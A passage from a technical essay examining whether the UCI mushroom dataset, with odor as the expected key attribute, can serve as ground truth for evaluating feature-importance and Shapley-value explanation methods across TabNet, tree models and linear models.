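where $d_c[i]$ is the $c$-th number from step $i$. Suppose the three sums for a mushroom are 6, 3 and 1, and odor's weights in the three masks are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Each mask sums to 1, so odor's share is (3.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/10, or 43%.

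A step can have a large weight in this calculation but little effect on the prediction. After the last step, TabNet adds up the positive numbers from all the steps, position by position, and passes the eight totals through a final linear layer. If that layer gives one of the totals a coefficient near zero, the numbers in that position still raise $\eta$ but hardly change the output. Two large contributions could also cancel in the final layer, and both would still count in full toward $\eta$.

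TabNet's settings also affect odor's share. At each step, the network multiplies an attribute's score by a factor that starts at 1. Each earlier mask multiplies this factor by $\gamma-M$, where $M$ is the attribute's weight in that mask and $\gamma$ was 1.5 for the mushrooms. If the first mask puts all its weight on odor, odor's factor in the second step is 0.5, while that of an unused attribute is 1.5, which pushes the second step toward other attributes. With $\gamma=1$, odor's factor would be zero and the second step would have to use other attributes. A separate penalty favors masks that concentrate on few attributes. Arık and Pfister tuned their settings on a validation set, but on a task this easy, several settings may well reach 100% accuracy with different shares for odor.

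### Why 43% and "less than 30%" are not comparable

Arık and Pfister didn't run LIME, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT on TabNet. The lower figures are for a different network, and the two experiments differed in almost every other way too.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Arık and Pfister |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Network with two hidden layers and dropout | TabNet with three decision steps |
| Accuracy | About 99% (validation) | 100% (test) |
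| Input for odor | A 0/1 column for each odor | One learned number for each odor |
| Source of the scores | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LIME, applied after training | Masks inside the network |
| Reported share | That of a typical mushroom in each of three groups | One figure for the dataset |

The difference in models alone could explain the result, because TabNet may rely more on odor than the other network does. In that case, 43% and "less than 30%" could both be correct. Thackshanaramana's results make this quite plausible. When two neural networks made the same predictions, their SHAP rankings had an average correlation of only 0.55, and 34.4% of such pairs fell below 0.5. Those comparisons used the same attribution method for both networks, whereas the TabNet comparison also changed the method.

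The two models also encode odor differently. TabNet has one mask weight for odor as a whole, so its share needs no further calculation. The 2019 network had a separate column for each odor, yet the charts show a single bar for odor. Ibrahim and colleagues must have combined the columns' scores, but they don't explain how, and the method affects the result. If two odor columns have scores of +0.3 and −0.2, adding them and then taking the absolute value gives 0.1, while adding their absolute values gives 0.5.

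The 2019 charts give each method three shares for odor, one per group. Each is the share for a single mushroom whose ranking was central, not an average over the dataset. An average could be higher or lower, and computing it would require the original 1,000 explanations.

Even with the same model and encoding, a larger share for odor would be better only if the smaller one were too low. Neither paper calculates what share odor should get. Arık and Pfister expect odor to have "high" importance because of its accuracy, but they don't say how high. A share of 100% would be wrong for TabNet, because odor alone misses 120 poisonous mushrooms, and a network that classifies every mushroom correctly must use at least one other feature.

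A better comparison would run the other three methods on the trained TabNet. If the masks gave odor 43% and all three methods gave it 25%, the disagreement would be about the same model. Researchers could then change the odor of some mushrooms and see how much TabNet's predictions moved. The masks can't be used to explain another network because they are part of TabNet.

TabNet's masks give 43% of the weight to odor, which is highly informative about the label. An even split among the 22 attributes would give odor only 4.5%. This difference makes some crude faults unlikely, such as uniform masks or a programming error that attaches the scores to the wrong columns. The result is also expected if TabNet relies on odor and its masks reflect that. But it can't establish that odor accounts for 43% of TabNet's decisions, or that the masks are more accurate than the other methods.

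### Later versions of the test

*Trompt* (2023) repeated the test with another neural network, again arguing that odor should score high, and added five tree-based models for comparison. *DOFEN* (2024) tested a network modeled on a forest of decision trees. The network builds many small trees from random combinations of conditions and learns how much weight to give each tree for a particular mushroom. An attribute's importance for that mushroom is the number of times it appears in the trees, with each appearance multiplied by the tree's weight. Its global score is the average over the training data.

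Odor came first in *DOFEN* with 13.15%, followed by spore-print color with 6.84% and gill size with 5.58%. The other 19 attributes shared almost three quarters of the total, averaging about 4% each. The paper counts the result as a success because the top three attributes closely match those of tree-based models. This differs from the earlier standard, a larger share for odor, by which the result would be far worse than TabNet's 43%. The paper's figures for the other six models are identical to those in *Trompt*, so they provide no new evidence about how stable those models' rankings are.

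Odor's low share may be due more to how the share is calculated than to odor's importance. Suppose each small tree tests four different attributes. Odor's share then could not exceed 25%, even if the network gave all its weight to trees that include odor, so a share of 13% could reflect quite a strong preference for it. TabNet's masks have no such ceiling because they can put all their weight on one attribute, so the two percentages measure different things.

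*InterpreTabNet*, the extension of TabNet whose masks highlighted the constant attribute veil-type, repeats the test less convincingly. Its test accuracy on the mushrooms averaged 96.62% over 20 random seeds, compared with 99.94% for the original TabNet and 100% for two of the other models. A rule based only on odor is more accurate. The loss of accuracy comes with a very strong penalty that makes the masks differ from one another. The procedure for setting the penalty also favors masks in which a few attributes stand out, so clear masks are partly a result of that selection and don't show that the highlighted attributes are the right ones.

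The masks reportedly highlight odor in three of the four steps, along with bruising, but the attribute names may be wrong. The prompt that asks GPT-4 to interpret the masks lists columns 5, 6 and 17 as bruises, odor and veil-type. Those names are correct if the columns are numbered from 1, starting with the label. But the label isn't an input to the network, and the same paper's census columns are numbered from 0 without the label. Under that numbering, mushroom columns 5, 6 and 17 would be gill attachment, gill spacing and ring number, and odor would be column 4, which none of the masks highlight.

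This would explain two oddities. A constant attribute would no longer seem important, and a network that neglected odor could easily be less accurate than a rule based on odor. Checking the paper's code should settle the question. GPT-4's commentary could hardly have revealed such an error, because GPT-4 generated it from the names in the prompt and would probably have produced equally fluent text about three other attributes.

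*Causal Discovery and Classification Using Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2024) ranks the attributes with a measure related to data compression. Lempel-Ziv complexity counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through a sequence. Odor comes first with a "causal strength" of 0.318, followed by cap surface with 0.304 and spore-print color with 0.244. The ten listed values add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of importance. Odor's 32% looks reasonable beside TabNet's 43%, but cap surface gets almost as much, even though the best rule based on it alone gets only 58% of the labels right. A test that looked only at odor would miss this. Cap surface might be more useful in combination with other attributes, though it appears in neither of Duch's rule sets. The table is also not enough evidence to call these strengths causal.

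A study that mentions the "UCI Mushroom dataset" may not use the 1987 table. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of how people understand explanations, describes a dataset of that name with 61,068 rows. That is one row fewer than 173 species with 353 rows each would give, so it is almost certainly the larger dataset that Wagner and colleagues simulated. A neural network using six attributes reached 78.2% accuracy. The argument that odor must score high doesn't apply to these data, because no attribute is strongly associated with the label.

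## Whether the trained model uses the known rule

The usual mushroom test depends on an unstated assumption that a model that predicts well must use the attributes in the known rule. Under this assumption, an accurate model must use odor because odor predicts the label, and a correct attribution method must give odor a high score. Chen and colleagues, who repeated TabNet's test with their own network in *Trompt*, come close to stating the assumption. They note that most models can exceed 95% accuracy with odor alone, and conclude that "a high feature importance is expected on Odor". But that accuracy only shows that a model can predict well from odor, and a model that also has the other 21 attributes may use those instead.

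### Models that agree on every row

The attribute values in the data have about 120 trillion possible combinations, of which the dataset contains 8,124. A model could classify each of the others as either edible or poisonous and still be 100% accurate on the dataset.

Duch's two rule sets both classify every row correctly, but they disagree about some mushrooms that aren't in the dataset. For example, an odorless mushroom with a white cap, broad gills and a black spore print, growing among leaves, is poisonous by rule 4 of the letter but edible by the tutorial's rules. No row matches this description, since both sets would have to classify it correctly, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy on the dataset which set it resembles. Duch's letter also mentions slightly longer variants that use gill size, gill spacing or the stalk surface above the ring.

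Redundant features also leave the training procedure with a choice that the data don't settle. Suppose two columns always have the same value, and a linear model needs a total weight of $w$ on the pair. Two common training methods, ridge regression and the lasso, both penalize large weights. Ridge regression adds up the squares of the weights, while the lasso adds up their absolute values. If the model splits the weight equally, the penalties are

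$$\text{ridge: } \left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2=\tfrac{w^2}{2}, \qquad \text{lasso: } \left|\tfrac{w}{2}\right|+\left|\tfrac{w}{2}\right|=|w|.$$

When two columns are identical, putting all the weight $w$ on one of them gives a penalty of $w^2$ under ridge regression and $|w|$ under the lasso. Splitting the weight evenly halves the ridge penalty but leaves the lasso penalty unchanged. Ridge regression therefore splits the weight, while the lasso may drop one column entirely. The predictions are the same either way, but the importance of each column differs.

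Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, found a similar effect in a neural network. They trained a network to 100% accuracy on images designed so that the relevant features were objects at the center and at the edge. Tests showed that the network used only the objects at the edge. Anyone who took the design as the ground truth would have penalized a method for correctly giving the center a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designing the data isn't enough, and they set their networks' weights by hand instead. The mushroom rules are an even weaker standard than their design, because the rules played no part in making the labels.

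### Six models, six rankings

Chen and colleagues listed the three most important attributes for their own network, Trompt, and for five models built from decision trees. A dash means the attribute wasn't in that model's top three.

| Model | Odor | Spore-print color | Gill color | Gill size | Cap color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 72.43% | – | – | 2.71% | – |
| Trompt | 24.93% | – | 5.73% | 8.13% | – |
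| XGBoost | 22.71% | 29.43% | – | – | 14.07% |
| Gradient boosting tree | 17.44% | 19.89% | 31.08% | – | – |
| Random forest | 15.11% | – | 10.42% | 12.37% | – |
| LightGBM | 12.96% | 22.08% | 14.95% | – | – |

CatBoost's second attribute was spore-print color, with 10.57%.

Odor's share ranges from 12.96% to 72.43% across the six models, and odor ranks first in only three of them. Gill color ranks in the top three for four of the six, although neither of Duch's rule sets uses it.

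Chen and colleagues consider Trompt's top attributes consistent with those of the tree models. They point out that only XGBoost selected cap color, and that without it the six lists draw on just four attributes. But cap color is one of the six attributes in the letter's rules, while gill size and gill color are not. XGBoost's unusual choice therefore has some basis in the rules, though rule 4 needs cap color for only eight mushrooms.

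The table can't show why the shares differ so much, because both the model and the importance measure may change from one row to the next. Trompt's scores come from inside the network. By default it has six layers, each with 128 sets of weights, and each set divides a total of 1 among the attributes. For a given mushroom, a layer's score for attribute $j$ is

$$\hat M_j=\sum_{p=1}^{128} W_p\,M_{p,j},$$

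where $M_{p,j}$ is the attribute's weight in set $p$, and $W_p$ is how much the network relies on that set for this mushroom. The $W_p$ also sum to 1. The final score is the average over the layers.

Programs for tree models calculate importance differently. By default, LightGBM counts the splits that use an attribute, CatBoost estimates how much the prediction changes when the attribute changes, and scikit-learn adds up reductions in impurity. If Chen and colleagues used these defaults, LightGBM's split count may understate the importance of odor.

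Odor's low share of 15% could instead describe the random forest fairly well. A random forest usually considers only a few randomly chosen attributes at each split. With four candidates out of 22, odor is available at about 18% of the splits, and the trees have to use other attributes at the rest.

Separating the two explanations would require applying the same measure to all six models. Permutation importance would work, since it needs only a model's predictions. If odor's share still varied widely, the models would differ in how much they rely on it. If most of the variation disappeared, differences between the measures would be the more likely cause.

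### Models with readable weights

Linear models allow the measure to stay fixed, because anyone can read their weights. Ustun and Rudin trained ten kinds of model on the mushroom data for *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* and printed the weights of several. In their ridge regression, narrow gills (0.75) count almost as much toward "poisonous" as a foul odor (0.79). The model has 113 weights and a test error of 1.7%, slightly higher than that of the odor-only rule.

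Comparing single columns can be misleading, because each attribute has several. The model also gives "no odor" a weight of −1.33 and broad gills a weight of −0.75. Changing a mushroom from odorless to foul therefore raises its score by 2.12, while changing its gills from broad to narrow raises it by 1.50. Other odor changes matter much less. Going from almond to fishy adds only 0.54, about a third of the effect of gill size.

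Shapley values can combine all of an attribute's columns into one score. In a linear model, under the shortcut that treats attributes as independent, the Shapley value of attribute $j$ for mushroom $x$ is

$$\phi_j(x)=w_j(x_j)-\frac{1}{8124}\sum_{i=1}^{8124}w_j(x_{ij}),$$

where $w_j(x_j)$ is the weight for the value that the mushroom has. This is simply that weight minus its average over the dataset. With the published counts for each attribute value, the average size of $\phi_j$ comes to 0.85 for odor and 0.64 for gill size. Gill size therefore matters about three quarters as much as odor to this model. A faithful explanation has to report it, although the letter's rules omit it.

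Ustun and Rudin also printed four linear models with a test error of 0.0%, and all four use gill size. The ridge model makes more errors, but its use of gill size need not come from having learned the task badly. The table below shows how much the score of each of the five models changes when odor goes from none to foul, gills from broad to narrow, or the spore print from black to green. SLIM is Ustun and Rudin's own method, which uses small whole numbers as weights. The elastic net combines the penalties of ridge regression and the lasso, and the support vector machine is trained to find a boundary that keeps the two classes as far apart as possible.

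| Model | Weights | Test error | Effect of gill size, relative to odor | Effect of spore print, relative to odor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 113 | 1.7% | 71% | 33% |
| Elastic net | 108 | 0.0% | 62% | 70% |
| Linear support vector machine | 99 | 0.0% | 64% | 129% |
| SLIM | 7 | 0.0% | 50% | 100% |
| Lasso | 21 | 0.0% | 35% | 85% |

The measure is the same in every row, so these differences come from the models. Even among the four models with no test errors, the relative effect of gill size ranges from 35% to 64%. A green spore print counts for less than a foul odor in two of them, the same in SLIM, and more in the support vector machine. SLIM uses the same five attributes as the tutorial's rules, but only two of those five appear in the letter's rules.

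An evaluator who used the letter's rules as the answer key for these models could wrongly reject a faithful method, for instance because it gives gill size a high score for the ridge model.

The test can also pass an unfaithful method. Suppose a linear model gives every odor a weight of zero, so odor has no effect on its predictions. A method that ignored the model and scored each attribute by its association with the labels would still rank odor first and pass. A bank that used such a method to check its credit model would learn which features predict repayment in its records, but it could easily miss that the model relies on postcode.

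### Importance across equally accurate models

Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well on the same data a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $M(h)$ is the performance of model $h$, and $h_0$ is the best model found, the set is

$$R_\epsilon=\{h : M(h)\ge M(h_0)-\epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loss of performance that one is willing to accept.

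Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measured how far the models in such a set agree on what matters. They were concerned about "x-hacking", which means choosing a model for the explanation it gives when others predict just as well. Their measure finds the feature that the most models rank in their top $k$, and reports the share of models that leave it out:

$$\text{XHack}=1-\max_{f}\frac{\text{number of models in } R_\epsilon \text{ with feature } f \text{ in their top } k}{\text{number of models in } R_\epsilon}.$$

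Chen and colleagues' table gives a simple example, if we treat its six models as equally accurate. For $k=1$, the best-supported feature is odor, which ranks first in three of the six models, so XHack is 0.5. For $k=2$, odor and spore-print color are each in the top two in four models, so XHack is 0.33. For $k=3$, odor is in the top three in every model, so XHack is 0. Woźnica and colleagues take 0 to mean that no one can manipulate the explanation without giving up performance. This seems too strong, because someone could still play down odor by reporting LightGBM, where it has 13%, or emphasize it by reporting CatBoost, where it has 72%.

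They applied the measure to 28 datasets, using AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train and select models automatically. AutoGluon's good models agreed fairly well on which features were important, while H2O's agreed much less. Some of this gap may come from how importance was measured, because they used permutation importance for all of AutoGluon's models but a measure based on the network's weights for H2O's deep-learning models.

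*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the attributions of near-optimal networks that predict the same class for the same input. Even networks of the same design often had markedly different attributions when they started from different random weights. On the image datasets, the agreement hardly changed with the tolerance $\epsilon$, so requiring higher accuracy would not have made the attributions more alike. This is some evidence against treating high accuracy as a sign that a model has found the expected features, although images are quite unlike the mushroom table.

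One response is to report a feature's importance as a range over all accurate models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reviews work of this kind in a field where equally accurate models rely on different genes. The lower end of the range can support the premise behind the mushroom test. If a feature is important in every accurate model, an evaluator can expect it to score high without inspecting the particular model.

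Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, calculated such ranges exactly for small trees. They penalized each tree for its errors and its number of leaves, listed every tree whose penalty was within 5% of the lowest, and found each feature's minimum and maximum importance among those trees. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, two features that recorded how often they went to bars were the most important in all the good trees, so the premise holds for those data and that kind of model.

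Xin and colleagues didn't include the mushroom data, but their method works on 0/1 columns, so it would suit the data. The result would apply only to small trees, because the penalty on leaves excludes models that, like ridge regression, rely a little on each of many redundant features.

### How far the premise holds for odor

A defender of the mushroom test could reply that training isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits the data. Most training procedures favor strong predictors, and odor is by far the strongest.

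There is good evidence that trained models use the known rule. Odor is among the top three attributes for all six models in Chen and colleagues' table, and it has substantial weight in all five linear models above. Ustun and Rudin also ran C5.0, a rule-learning program, which produced the same rules as Duch's for bad odors and green spores. For an ordinary model trained on all 22 attributes, a score near zero for odor would be a reason to suspect the feature-importance method or the code.

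The evidence is weaker for the other rules. C5.0's third rule for poisonous mushrooms combines a scaly stalk below the ring with narrow gills, while Duch's combines it with no odor and the color of the stalk. Spore-print color isn't among the top three features for the random forest or Trompt. The premise is therefore reasonable for odor, somewhat less so for spore-print color, and poor for the other four attributes in the letter.

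Agreement between models is also limited evidence. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on ratings of white wine, where all five tree models ranked alcohol first. Trompt's top three features were fixed acidity, volatile acidity and pH, and only volatile acidity appeared in any tree model's top three. Chen and colleagues describe the importances as comparable. The difference could mean that Trompt's scores are wrong, or that the network relies on different features from the tree models.

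Accuracy could still prove that a model uses odor if we knew the highest accuracy any model can reach without it. Let $a$ be that accuracy on the 8,124 rows, and suppose a trained model has a higher accuracy $A$. If we set the odor input to "none" for every row, the model can no longer use odor, so its accuracy is at most $a$. Its predictions must therefore change for at least a fraction $A-a$ of the rows.

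In the dataset, spore-print color, the next best single attribute, gets 86.8% of the labels right, so $a$ is at least 86.8%. It is probably much higher, because other attributes also overlap with odor, as buff gills do. Deleting the odor column and retraining a few flexible models would give a better estimate. If they still reached 100%, no level of accuracy could show that a model uses odor. If they reached only 95%, a perfect model would have to rely on odor for at least 5% of the rows, though odor still might not be its most important attribute.

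One could also reply that a model's behavior on nonexistent mushrooms is irrelevant. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should depend only on a model's behavior on realistic inputs. On this view, the letter's rules and the tutorial's rules should get the same explanation for every mushroom in the table, because they always give the same answer there. The distinction between what predicts the model's output and what the model uses would then matter much less.

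This doesn't make the letter's six attributes the right answer. If only the model's behavior on the dataset counts, gill color explains the output for a foul-smelling mushroom with buff gills as well as odor does, since either one is enough to predict it. The reply also leaves out that people often want an explanation so they can anticipate how a model will handle new cases. A newly added species could easily have buff gills and no odor, and whether the model called it poisonous would depend on which of the two attributes it had learned to use.

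## What share of the importance odor should get

The share of the importance that odor should get depends on how importance is defined. Sensible definitions give very different shares for the same mushrooms, so even complete knowledge of the data doesn't settle the question.

### Odor and spore print as predictors

Suppose someone has to guess the label of every mushroom in the table but can look at only one or two attributes. The best strategy is to group the mushrooms by those attributes and guess the more common label in each group. For example, 1,648 edible and 224 poisonous mushrooms have a black spore print, so the best guess for that group is "edible", which is right 1,648 times. Adding up the correct guesses across all groups, using the counts in OpenML's copy of the data, gives the following results.

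| Attributes known | Correct labels, out of 8,124 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,208 | 51.80% |
| Spore-print color | 7,052 | 86.80% |
| Odor | 8,004 | 98.52% |
| Both | 8,076 | 99.41% |

The last row comes from cross-tabulating odor and spore print color. Odorless mushrooms with a white spore print are the only combination that includes both labels, with 576 edible and 48 poisonous. Guessing "edible" for all of them leaves 48 errors, the same number as Duch's first two rules, so no rules using only these two attributes can make fewer errors on this dataset.

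One way to measure an attribute's importance is to count the correct labels it adds on its own. Odor adds 8,004 − 4,208 = 3,796, and spore print adds 7,052 − 4,208 = 2,844. Odor's share of the combined gain is 3,796/6,640, or 57%.

Another way is to start with both attributes and remove one at a time. Removing odor lowers the number of correct labels from 8,076 to 7,052, a drop of 1,024. Removing the spore print lowers it to 8,004, a drop of 72. Odor's share is then 1,024/(1,024 + 72), or 93%.

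The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the attributes can be added:

$$\phi_{\text{odor}}=\frac{3796+1024}{2}=2410, \qquad \phi_{\text{spore}}=\frac{2844+72}{2}=1458.$$

Together these make up the whole improvement of 3,868 labels, and odor's share is 62%.

The three definitions differ in how they treat overlap. Either attribute can supply the same improvement of 2,772 labels (3,796 − 1,024, or 2,844 − 72). The first definition counts this overlap once for each attribute, the second leaves it out, and the Shapley value splits it evenly. Each has a reasonable use. The first shows a mushroom picker who can check only one attribute how much it adds alone. Someone who already records both and wants to drop one can use the second to see how many correct labels would be lost.

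The idea of dividing a model's performance this way is older than SHAP. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1987, when a statistician proposed dividing up the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

The same three calculations give odor somewhat different shares when Gini impurity is the measure of performance. Grouping the mushrooms by odor reduces the average impurity of the groups from 0.499 to 0.029, grouping them by spore print reduces it to 0.216, and grouping them by both reduces it to 0.011.

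| Definition of importance | Odor's share by accuracy | Odor's share by Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement from the attribute alone | 57% | 62% |
| Shapley value | 62% | 69% |
| Loss when the attribute is removed | 93% | 92% |

### How a redundant column changes the shares

Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes Shapley values even though it adds no information. The mushroom counts make a good example. Suppose the table had a second odor column identical to the first. There are now six orders in which the three columns can be added. The original odor column comes first in two of them and adds 3,796 correct labels. In one order it follows the spore print but precedes its copy, and adds 1,024. In the other three its copy is already there, so it adds nothing. The spore print adds 2,844 when it comes first and 72 otherwise. The averages are

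$$\phi_{\text{odor}}=\phi_{\text{copy}}=\frac{3796}{3}+\frac{1024}{6}=1436, \qquad \phi_{\text{spore}}=\frac{2844}{3}+\frac{2\cdot 72}{3}=996.$$

Duplicating the odor column lowers odor's share from 62% to 37%, but the two odor columns together get 74%. If the spore print column were duplicated instead, odor would get 50%. When importance is measured by the loss on removal, duplicating odor reduces its share from 93% to zero and the spore print gets everything, because removing either odor column causes no loss while the other remains.

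No other mushroom attribute is an exact copy of odor, but many overlap with it, as buff gills do. The shares therefore depend partly on how Schlimmer divided the field guide's descriptions into columns. Stalk color has two columns, one for above the ring and one for below. If it had only one, the other attributes' Shapley values would probably change a little, even though the mushrooms would be the same.

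This can matter outside a test, such as in a fairness audit. Kumar and colleagues imagine two audits of a model where a sensitive feature is perfectly correlated with a harmless-looking one. An auditor who counts both as features will report a different importance for the sensitive feature than an auditor who leaves out the duplicate.

Knowledge of causes might settle some of these cases. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), as Kumar and colleagues describe it, averages only over orders that fit what is known about causes. If one feature completely determines another, the cause can get all the credit. This doesn't help much with the mushrooms, because a mushroom's species presumably determines both its odor and its spore print, so neither causes the other. Kumar and colleagues also consider it a significant limitation that the scores depend so heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

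### Explaining a model that uses only odor

The shares so far describe the data. The right share might seem clearer for a trained model whose workings are completely known. The odor-only model outputs 1 for a bad odor and 0 otherwise, so it ignores the spore print.

The model outputs 1 for a mushroom with a foul odor and a chocolate-colored spore print. Its average output over the table is 3,796/8,124 = 0.467, so if odor and spore-print color are the only two features, their Shapley values must sum to 0.533. To calculate each value, we need the model's expected output when only one feature is known, and there are two ways to fill in the other.

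The interventional version is the common shortcut of drawing the unknown features from the whole table. The conditional version, which is Lundberg and Lee's definition, draws them only from rows that match the known features. If $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X$ for a random row, with $X_{\bar S}$ its values for the unknown features, the expected outputs are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

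*shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating conditional values, calls interventional values "marginal". Other papers call them "off-manifold" because the filled-in inputs may be unlike any real data.

The two versions differ here only when the spore print is known and the odor isn't. The interventional version draws the odor from all rows in the table, 46.7% of which have a bad odor. The conditional version draws it only from the 1,632 rows with a chocolate spore print, of which 1,584 (97.1%) have a bad odor.

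| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Odor (foul) | 1 | 1 |
| Spore print (chocolate) | 0.467 | 0.971 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, learning the odor raises the expected output by 0.533 in either order, and learning the spore print never changes it:

$$\phi_{\text{odor}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.467)+(1-0.467)\bigr]=0.533, \qquad \phi_{\text{spore}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.467-0.467)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.$$

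In the conditional version, the spore print gives away most of what the odor would have told us:

$$\phi_{\text{odor}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.467)+(1-0.971)\bigr]=0.281, \qquad \phi_{\text{spore}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.971-0.467)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.252.$$

For the same model and the same mushroom, odor gets 53% of the importance in the conditional version and 100% in the other. The remaining 47% in the conditional version goes to the spore print, although the model does not use it.

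The 48 edible mushrooms with a chocolate spore print have no odor, so the model outputs 0 for them. The interventional scores are −0.467 for odor and zero for the spore print, while the conditional scores are −0.719 and +0.252. The spore print's conditional score correctly reflects that most chocolate-spored mushrooms have a bad odor, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model used the spore print as evidence of poison.

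Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. A program labeled SHAP may calculate either version. According to Kumar and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose program in effect calculates interventional scores. A faster program for decision trees uses the training rows in each branch to estimate conditional values, but it doesn't credit features that the trees don't use. For the odor-only model, it would therefore give the spore print a score of zero, while the exact conditional calculation would give it a nonzero score.

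### The case for fidelity to the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is right and that Lundberg and Lee's definition is a mistake. They distinguish a feature of a real object from the value entered into a program. Odor and spore print go together in real mushrooms, but anyone can enter a different odor without changing the spore print. The entered values cause the program's output, regardless of what causes what in nature. To find the effect of setting one input, we should therefore keep the other inputs' usual distribution, as the interventional version does. On this view, SHAP's shortcut was correct, and attempts to improve it by conditioning make it worse.

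In their simplest example, which has the same structure as the mushroom calculation, two features are always equal, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. The conditional version still gives the second feature half the credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion from an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that can never change the model's output. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model gave seven of them zero weight, but the conditional version assigned nonzero scores to all seven. They worry that in a fairness audit, an explanation could make a model appear to use a sensitive feature that had been kept out of it.

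They also found that conditional scores can depend heavily on tiny details of the data. If no two rows share a value for any feature, knowing one feature is enough to identify the row. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score. Adding a very small amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. The mushroom attributes have at most 12 values each, so a single attribute never identifies a row, although several together can.

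Two sets of experiments seem to support the interventional side. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct score for feature $j$, where $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Over 1,000 runs, the interventional scores were closer to this standard. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models as sums of separate parts so they could read each feature's contribution directly. They measured error as the cosine distance from the true contributions, which is zero when the proportions match exactly. For a neural network trained on Boston house prices, the error was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.209 for SHAPR, which estimates conditional values.

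These results don't settle the dispute, because both standards define importance by what the model computes. For a linear model, $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so conditional scores were bound to do worse whenever the features were correlated. SHAPR's poor results, which Carmichael and Scheirer describe as surprising, are to be expected given the difference in definitions. Errors in estimating the conditional probabilities may have added to the gap. The experiments do show that programs can calculate interventional scores quite accurately for models like these.

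### The case for fidelity to the data

On the other side, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They too hold that only a model's behavior on realistic inputs should affect its explanation. Gill size gets an interventional score of zero in a model that follows the letter's rules, but a nonzero score in one that follows the tutorial's. Conditional scores are the same for both models because they are calculated only from rows in the table, where the models agree.

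Frye and colleagues argue that the interventional version can hide a bias. Using census data, they trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The conditional scores hardly changed. They consider the zero misleading because the network treats men and women much as it did before.

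Sundararajan and Najmi's audit and this experiment both involve a model that doesn't respond to a sensitive feature, but their conclusions are opposite. The disagreement is about whether a model "uses" a feature when it relies on others correlated with it. Changing only the entry for sex wouldn't change the new network's output, so the zero is correct as a measure of that effect, but it doesn't show that the network treats both sexes alike. The conditional score can reveal a difference in treatment but can't explain it. In the mushroom example, the spore print gets 0.252 because it is correlated with odor, even though nobody designed the model to use odor as a substitute for the spore print.

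Frye and colleagues also tested the two versions on artificial data with a known answer. Each data point had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, but in 1% of the points the first five broke the pattern. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. They argued that a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. The interventional version failed to do this for between a quarter and two thirds of the outliers, depending on how noisy the data were. The conditional version failed much less often, mainly because the interventional calculation combined values that don't occur together and so created outliers of its own. This time the standard for a correct explanation came from how the data were made rather than from an inspection of the model, which favors the conditional version.

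The most useful result for the mushroom test concerns models that predict as well as possible. For a model that labels every mushroom correctly, the conditional expected output is simply

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=P(\text{poisonous}\mid x_S),$$

the share of matching rows that are poisonous. Anyone can count this from the table without knowing anything about the model. All perfectly accurate models therefore have the same conditional Shapley values, however different their workings.

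Frye and colleagues checked this connection on survey data about drug use. They used ten yes-or-no features to train a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values closely matched the original forest's conditional scores. They measured accuracy as the chance of being right when the label is drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. For the mushroom groups, this equals one minus the Gini impurity, so the 69% in the earlier table is also odor's global conditional share for a perfect model, if odor and spore print are the only features considered.

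The best defense of using the mushroom data as a ground truth is that, if a method claims to estimate conditional Shapley values and the model makes no errors on the table, the correct scores can be calculated from the data. With 22 attributes, the calculation involves about four million subsets for each mushroom, but each step only requires counting rows. An evaluator could then check the method's figure for odor against the exact share. This defense doesn't apply to the comparison between TabNet and the older methods, because LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't estimate conditional Shapley values, and neither do TabNet's masks.

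### Choosing by purpose

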